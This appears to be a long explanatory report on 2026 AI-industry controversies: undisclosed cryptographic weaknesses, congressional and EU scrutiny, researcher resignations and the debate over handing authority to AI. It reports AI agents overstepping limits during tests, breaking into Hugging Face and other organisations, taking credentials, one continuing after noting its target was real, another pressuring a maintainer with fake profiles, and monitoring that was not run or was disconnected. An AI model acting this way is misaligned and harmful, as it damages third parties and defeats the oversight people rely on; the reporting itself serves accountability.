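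Reactions to the disclosure have been mixed. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) calls the process messy and describes how the lack of information led to dire speculation, including fears for the banking system. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that a US official felt the need to tell people they did not have to hoard food. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and cause outages. These critics mainly object that nobody will say which systems are at risk. Few of them want the companies to publish the attack.

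The companies also stood to gain from the announcement, which advertised the power of their unreleased models just over two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The British agency confirmed the discovery, so the companies' interests don't make it doubtful. If the attack is practical, the companies could prove it without revealing how it works, by recovering a key chosen by an independent cryptographer. If the attack only makes a curve somewhat weaker than expected, they could not do this, and outsiders would need to see the mathematics.

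The companies also may not get to decide how long the secrecy lasts. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to demand to see significant findings first. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions. But the companies' joint statement endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of the sources said some cryptographers from outside the United States might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

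### Who knew, who could check, and for how long

| Case | Who was told | Who could verify | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Staff and the public heard a general accusation without evidence | A law firm, after the board had lost; OpenAI published only a summary | None |
| OpenAI's exit terms | Departing staff, who could not reveal the terms | No outsider, until Vox obtained documents | None, until exposure forced a retreat |
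| Cryptographic weaknesses | The US government first, then its British partner and at least one other company | Government specialists and others with access, who cannot publish the details | None announced |

None of the three cases of secrecy had an end date, yet outsiders have been far more understanding of the cryptography statement than of the other two, at least in its first days. Most people can see why publishing a way to attack encryption might hurt them. It is much harder to see how it would have hurt the public to learn what Altman had allegedly concealed, or that OpenAI's former staff had promised not to criticise it. The AI companies in the cryptography case also reported their findings to a government that could regulate them, whereas OpenAI's exit terms kept information from anyone who might have objected.

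Security researchers who find a flaw often give the software maker a deadline to fix it before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero generally allows 90 days. Deadlines are harder to apply to a mathematical weakness in encryption, because nobody can patch it and every affected system has to switch to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publication could do harm even after systems have switched because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

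The companies therefore have good reason not to promise a date for publishing the method now. They could still set a date for independent cryptographers to review whether it still needs to be secret, and let the cryptographers publish their conclusion without revealing the method.

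## What happens when regulators examine how AI companies test dangerous models?

Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing their own unreleased models. Frontier AI companies run such tests to learn whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. They test in closed environments, under policies they write themselves, and largely choose what to publish about the results. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models had escaped these environments during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Members of the US Congress demanded the records. By early December the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

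### Why companies test dangerous abilities themselves

Each company's policy sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes one of Anthropic's thresholds, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. The company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, much as biologists chose the containment levels for their own experiments.

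Members of the AI safety community regard this testing as a duty, because a company that released a model before studying it would be experimenting on the public. The tests also require staff to remove some protections, such as the filters that block requests for help with hacking in a public product. With the filters on, testers would learn little about what the model could do for someone who stole it or a user who got round the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic both switch such filters off for these tests.

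Under European law, companies are also expected to test their models. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Regulators therefore have little reason to object to the tests themselves, but more reason to worry about containment, because a company may be running its most capable model with the fewest protections in an environment no outsider has inspected.

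### The breaches of summer 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had probably broken into its systems. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a computer. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had given its models a difficult hacking test, and that they had tried to get the answers from Hugging Face's database. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

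The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face. They also got into a few accounts on other services, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, is more embarrassing than the company's first statement. In late May, a team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the activity was. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold.

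OpenAI's first announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. The runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In the worst case, Claude took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. Another victim was a security company. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

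Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' values. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. But the oldest of the three models continued after writing in its reasoning that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into this difference because the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

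In these cases a safety test caused the harm, though the damage disclosed so far is limited. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach resulted from OpenAI's decisions about how to develop and evaluate its system. OpenAI's account largely supports this, since the company decided which protections to remove and where to run its monitors.

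Outside testers have had similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed on 4 August that models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions involving real people or services during its tests. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person in charge of it. Moving the tests out of the companies would therefore not be enough to contain the models. Someone other than the organisation running a test needs to check the environment before it starts.

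### Congress asks for the records

The first request from Congress was bipartisan. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). In their letter of 31 July, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they expressed concern that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity as it happened.

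Twenty-nine House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August and asked it to publish its logs, the detailed records of what the agents did (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They gave the company two weeks to reply. They asked how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised limits, and whom OpenAI had told. They also asked about a Reuters report that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests.

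A similar letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), challenged the company's description of its breaches as operational failures. Anthropic had based that description on what its models wrote while reasoning, but its own research had found that such writing often omits what drives a model's behaviour. The lawmakers asked whether the company had any other evidence. The question mattered because the answer affects the remedy. If Claude attacked real systems only because it had been misled about the test, better test environments might fix most of the problem. If something else drove its behaviour, Anthropic would need to change the model, and the company has an obvious interest in the milder explanation.

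OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and pointed to its published reports and to an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits in the AI safety community. Casar (2026) answered that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they missed both the first unauthorised activity in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

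The restrictions were a weakness, but METR and Redwood published their own report and admitted they could not rule out errors in their analysis. Outsiders learned more from it than from OpenAI's summary of the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. Still, a legislator may reasonably doubt the independence of investigators whom a company chose from a community whose members largely know one another, even if the investigators did careful work.

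Casar also rejected Anthropic's reply, complaining that the company had not fully answered most of the questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had said how often its models had acted outside their limits in the past year. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer.

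The companies had some reason not to publish everything. Anthropic said it was holding back most transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and complete logs could also help other attackers. Letting congressional investigators read the logs confidentially would have avoided this danger, but the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel the companies to do anything. In another letter, also dated 10 August, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to arrange public hearings with the chief executives.

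### The European Commission steps in

The European Commission can compel answers. On 31 July its officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before telling the public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials were still deciding whether to follow up more formally. Two days later the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models.

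The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls such dialogue the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if it is not sufficient. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 14 October Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but did not name any company.

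The Commission can fine a company for refusing a formal request for information or giving misleading answers, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been accused of breaking the law. In August the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

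On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not found that either company broke the Act. If it opens proceedings, the companies will be able to see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine, under procedures that the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces.

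### Does the AI Act cover a laboratory test?

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website. The exemption is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to the Act's preamble, hosted online by the Future of Life Institute. Both breaches happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. OpenAI has another argument, because it never planned to sell its prototype.

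Opponents of this reading can point to an exception, because the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can reply that it planned a closed test and that an accident does not turn it into a real-world one. But then, oddly, a company that deliberately tested an agent on live systems with their owners' permission would have to follow the Act, while one whose containment failed would not. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which favours stricter controls on AI, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes.

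The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. An analysis by Apollo Research's Pistillo, written before the breaches, partly supports the first point. The Act covers an AI system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", which could include an unreleased system that its staff use for everyday work. But Pistillo thought that testing before such use arguably falls outside the Act. The words "in the Union" could also exclude systems that a company uses only in the United States.

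Another argument relies on the duty of companies that sell the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's lifecycle. The Commission considers that the lifecycle begins with the main pre-training run, long before release, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Careless testing could therefore breach the Act even if the Act does not regulate the test itself. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg mentioned a similar theory, that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

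The lifecycle argument is strongest for models that a company goes on to sell. Anthropic's breaches involved Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which belong to its product lines, as well as an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, another named product, copied some of Hugging Face's private data, but OpenAI's unreleased prototype did most of the damage. The Commission might therefore be able to act only on the smaller part of the Hugging Face breach.

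Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to cover escaped models, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

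The Commission can fine companies that breach the rules on general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The European Commission says its powers include asking a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This contradicts Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, who told MLex that fines are the most the AI Office can do because it cannot restrict models from the European market. His other doubt, that a ban might achieve little if people could still get the model online, is harder to answer.

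### The White House accord

The Trump administration has used voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Meta had refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most other leading Western developers accepted, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

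Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors a month before they know what the controls must achieve. Because the companies hire the auditors, critics could also repeat Casar's complaint about hand-picked investigators. The auditors would be more convincing if they could inspect a test environment before a dangerous test, publish their findings, and keep their contracts after an unwelcome report. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

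### Did disclosure earn credit or invite enforcement?

OpenAI's disclosure in July was only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent, although it came forward within a day of making the connection. Anthropic's case is a better test of voluntary disclosure, because the two victims it had reached didn't know about the breaches and it might never have been found out. It told Irregular and the affected organisations three days after identifying the breaches, and told the public three days later.

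The disclosures earned both companies some thanks but also led to demands for more information. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration, and the Commission's officials acknowledged the early warnings. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI for a fuller account. When OpenAI published one, Casar used what it revealed about the missed warnings in a harsher letter. By December, the reported investigations targeted the two companies that had come forward.

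This sequence does not show that disclosure caused the enforcement. The breaches were serious, and the Commission reportedly made its formal requests only after finding the voluntary documents inadequate. A company that hid a breach could also expect worse treatment if a victim or employee revealed it.

Investigations may discourage companies from looking for breaches even more than from reporting them. Anthropic found its six bad runs, about one in every 23,500 it reviewed, only because it searched. Executives at other companies could conclude that if they never search their records, they will have nothing to disclose and no investigation to face.

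A bill in Congress could leave that incentive in place. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to report certain dangerous events, but only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. (Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.) The draft dates from 13 July, before either company's disclosure. As written, it might not require companies to report breaches like last summer's, which began in structured tests.

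Regulators could encourage honesty by reducing penalties for companies that search for breaches and report them promptly, much as Britain's financial regulator reduced Barclays' LIBOR fine for settling early. They could also require all frontier AI companies to search their test records regularly, so that none could avoid scrutiny by not looking. If the Commission fines Anthropic without saying how much its disclosure counted in its favour, other companies will have less reason to search their own records.

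## How do outsiders judge people who build what they think could cause extinction?

Frontier AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities partly because many of their own staff fear that a later model could kill everyone. Two norms of the AI safety community make it ordinary to hold this fear and still work there: members state a personal probability of human extinction, and some take jobs at the companies they fear in order to make the technology safer. Neither norm drew much public notice until September 2026, when a young researcher resigned and millions of people learned of both.

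### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September he wrote on X that he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He accused them of racing to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that could improve itself.

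Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who quit Anthropic thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were caught in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at both companies could not withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake.

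Coxon also wrote that senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Some then confirmed this in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Within five days Coxon's thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's thread got when he left OpenAI.

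People had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten by June 2025. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of Anthropic's founders, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) called it unusual for people who were keeping their jobs to back Coxon's claim so openly.

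### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, but someone who doesn't know the community's custom of putting numbers on beliefs may mistake it for a measurement. Nobody can check it the way they can check a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rains on days with a 10% forecast. Members of the community accept this weakness because a phrase such as "serious risk" could mean 1% to one person and 50% to another.

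People can also infer little from the figure about the models they use today. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This is compatible with the estimate, because Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to align. But a person who hears only the estimate may think the chatbot on their phone has a one in ten chance of killing them.

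Insiders and outsiders can also draw opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which an effective altruist sees as a reason to spend a career on the problem and many other people see as a reason to forbid anyone from taking the risk.

An essay on the computer scientist Cal Newport's website, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the estimate as a threat. That is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing something he wants to prevent, and whose figure covers AI from every developer. Still, an AI company has some control over the risk, because it can stop building. If an engineer said that her own bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing, people would mostly ask why she was still working on it, not how she had arrived at the number.

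Other sceptics suspected that the warnings were hype. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Joe Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, vouched for Hubinger's sincerity in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton wrote that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. A company can still profit from its staff's sincere fears, because calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

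A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained, more practically, that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". An extinction estimate can help a researcher choose a job, but most other people can't act on it.

### More departures and a call to leave

Benton had left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned. METR had just helped investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Benton argued that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that people would not demand restraint while they could not see what was happening. He wanted companies to report incidents and near-misses and to submit to independent assessments.

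By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made today's AI possible, published an open letter in Transformer, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". Bengio admitted that he had once played down the danger because he loved his research and did not want to believe it could do harm. He now thought safety staff at these companies might be making the same mistake. He wrote that their work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to getting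 the next model ready to ship.

Bengio said he was not judging those who stayed, and he granted that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also stood to gain if they left, because he was hiring for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers of the letter that LawZero needed "people like you", and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He stated this interest openly, and his argument does not depend on it, but a researcher deciding whether to resign should know about it.

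The companies mostly responded without denying the danger. Amodei published a plan to keep building. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and other institutions to restrain the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Bengio had already complained to the UN Security Council in September that companies admit the risk but "offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

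Many outsiders wanted more than an admission. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released the "MisAnthropic Statement", which criticised the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The centre is part of the AI safety community, so the dispute was also among people who agree that AI could cause extinction.

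### The case for working at a frontier AI company

Those who stay usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Companies will build extremely powerful AI whether or not safety-minded people help them.
2. The outcome is more likely to be good if safety-minded people are among those building the most capable models.
3. They would have less influence from outside.
4. The good they do outweighs the harm of helping a company compete.

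Therefore, a safety-minded person who can do useful work at a frontier AI company should do it.

People often leave out the fourth premise, but the argument fails without it, because someone could have great influence inside a company and still do more harm than good.

The claim that companies will build the technology anyway is more convincing when applied to one researcher than to all of them. If Coxon leaves, Anthropic can hire someone else to do pretraining. But when thousands of people stay for this reason, they supply the labour that keeps the race going. Coxon told Time that his colleagues had an "atmosphere of almost resignation" about the race. Benton knew people who felt trapped between continuing and letting less conscientious people take over, but he insisted that "this is technology that we are choosing to build". He thought even holding progress at its current pace could help.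 He also noted that companies that agreed to slow down together would risk breaking antitrust law. A legislature could change the law to allow such agreements.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rejected the idea that everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. If some developers are racing willingly, there is good reason to doubt that one cautious company's withdrawal would achieve much, since the others would keep going. But this is not a reason to think that regulation would fail, because a law would bind the willing racers too.

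Karnofsky also said a careful company might improve the odds by developing cheap safety measures that competitors might copy, trying out policies that regulators could later require, and gathering evidence about what advanced AI can do. Carlsmith, explaining his own move to Anthropic, said he felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without the company.

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the careful company, so critics look at how competition has changed that company. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes Coxon as saying that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, so dropping it is evidence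 against the idea that careful people at leading AI companies will hold back when they need to. Benton thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's.

American companies say that China must not win the race, and each says the same about its American rivals. Bengio rejected both arguments. He said that leading is of little use to anyone who does not know how to build the technology safely, and that neither country and none of the companies is ready. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence supports his point. A careful leader could still use its lead to slow down and look for a plan, but only if its competitors were far enough behind.

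There is good evidence that influence is harder to get from outside. METR and Redwood Research had only six days of supervised access when they investigated OpenAI's agents, while the company's own staff could read the records whenever they liked. But staying inside can limit what people say publicly. Carlsmith agreed to get Anthropic's approval before publishing anything specifically about his work there. He could still write freely about other subjects, but expected that informal pressure might affect what he said. Coxon probably influenced more people by resigning than he had as an employee. He could do so only because he had been an insider, which suggests that people may need to work at a company for a while to gain influence, but may not need to stay.

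People disagree most about whether these builders do more good than harm. Carlsmith thought Anthropic was beneficial on average, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He thought everyone who takes a job at Anthropic should face the possibility that the company itself will cause human extinction. These views are consistent if other companies would create much the same danger without Anthropic.

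Many outsiders instead think that nobody should help impose a deadly risk on people who have not agreed to it, even if someone worse would do it otherwise. Antonin, a software engineer, holds roughly this view and compares Coxon to the Facebook employee who exposed the company's research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls. No estimate of Anthropic's net effect will settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether a good expected outcome is enough to justify taking part.

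The argument also supports some jobs better than others. Hubinger's job is to find out how to control AI, while Coxon's was to make it more capable. A pretraining researcher can say that a careful company must stay competitive to have any influence, but that reasoning would justify almost any job at the company, including selling its products. Staff can also hold very valuable shares, so outsiders have reason to ask how much of the case for staying is about safety.

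### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November, six days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Axios reported that a belief had spread among some of the company's employees that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), supporters of this belief reason that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide may be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

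Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and did not say how many employees held this view. Mills also mentioned a company slide from several years ago, revealed during a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is weak evidence of what the company intends now.

In February 2026, Amodei told the New York Times that AI should take over "life-critical" decisions, though society would need time to adapt. The same month, he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for, a judgment he noted could derive from human values. He has also said that in many cases people should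 stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", in a post that Castro covered for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He opposed letting AI govern people but was more open to letting it do particular tasks on its own. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, gives his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI.

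The distinction works well for cars, because a passenger who lets a computer steer still chooses the destination. It works less well for weapons and for the imagined economy, because whom to kill and who gets how much are among the most political decisions, even when described as tasks. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out, Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Readers therefore could not tell which of them he still stood by.

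Rival executives presented themselves as defenders of human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with Amodei, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026).

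Amodei had a point, because Meta and OpenAI also build systems that make decisions for people, and neither executive specified in his remark which decisions people should keep. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, so they benefit if the public sees Anthropic as the one that wants machines in charge. This looks like boundary-work, with each executive placing himself on the human side of a line he has not defined. Their motives don't make the objection to a handover wrong, though, and people with no commercial stake have made it too. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, told Axios that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". His objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would apply even if an AI made better decisions than any governor.

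### How a hypothetical comes to sound like a plan

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the expectation of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He said some people in those circles think it would be good and others do not. Members of the community are used to separating a prediction from a recommendation, and both from a hypothetical claim such as "if an AI were demonstrably better at a decision, people should let it decide". A person can accept that claim while doubting that any AI will meet the condition. Others on a forum would test the claim by imagining cases where it goes wrong, without assuming that its author meant to act on it.

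The claim that a wise machine should rule sounds different when it comes from someone trying to build one. When a philosophy lecturer makes it, students can disagree and carry on with their day. Anthropic is building the machine, and has raised more than $81 billion from investors in its stock market debut alone. When its staff predict that people will hand over authority, an outsider may reasonably wonder whether they are also describing a product the company will sell.

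People who repeat a statement also tend to drop its conditions. The Axios article's opening was about surrendering "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI, but its headline was about "surrendering human free will". Most people who saw only the headline would not have learned that the employees were discussing systems that don't exist yet, or that Amodei wanted people to stay in charge of many decisions.

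Insiders can therefore fairly complain that outsiders misquote them, but the suspicion has some basis. A group that discusses an idea for years may stop finding it strange, as NASA's engineers stopped worrying about damaged seals, and may then build products based on it. Outsiders cannot attend the discussions, so they have to judge the company by what it does and what its leaders say. Amodei could have reassured more of them by going through his old remarks one by one and saying which decisions he would never give to an AI, however good it became.

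## Did the political attack on effective altruism change what the public believes?

In September 2026, US officials began attacking effective altruism by name as the ideology behind public fear of AI. Polls from that autumn found that most Americans were worried about AI, but they cannot show whether the attack changed anyone's mind. The officials built on an older charge that a few rich donors run the AI safety community as a hidden network. The evidence for that charge shows a well-funded network with some gaps in disclosure, but much of its activity is public, and the links critics cite do not prove a secret plan.

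### From congressional fellows to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to license developers of advanced AI, and his Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

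A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other organisations fund similar fellows. But Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows could help write rules for both companies. Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Several of the senators' offices said the senators made the decisions. Any harm would depend on what the fellows did in those offices.

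Several of the critics in Bordelon's reporting were academics who cared more about present harms than future ones. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, because few other companies could meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that the rules would burden those two companies and so help smaller ones.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made nearly the opposite accusation in November 2025, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in funding for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Her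 map of the field included hundreds of organisations.

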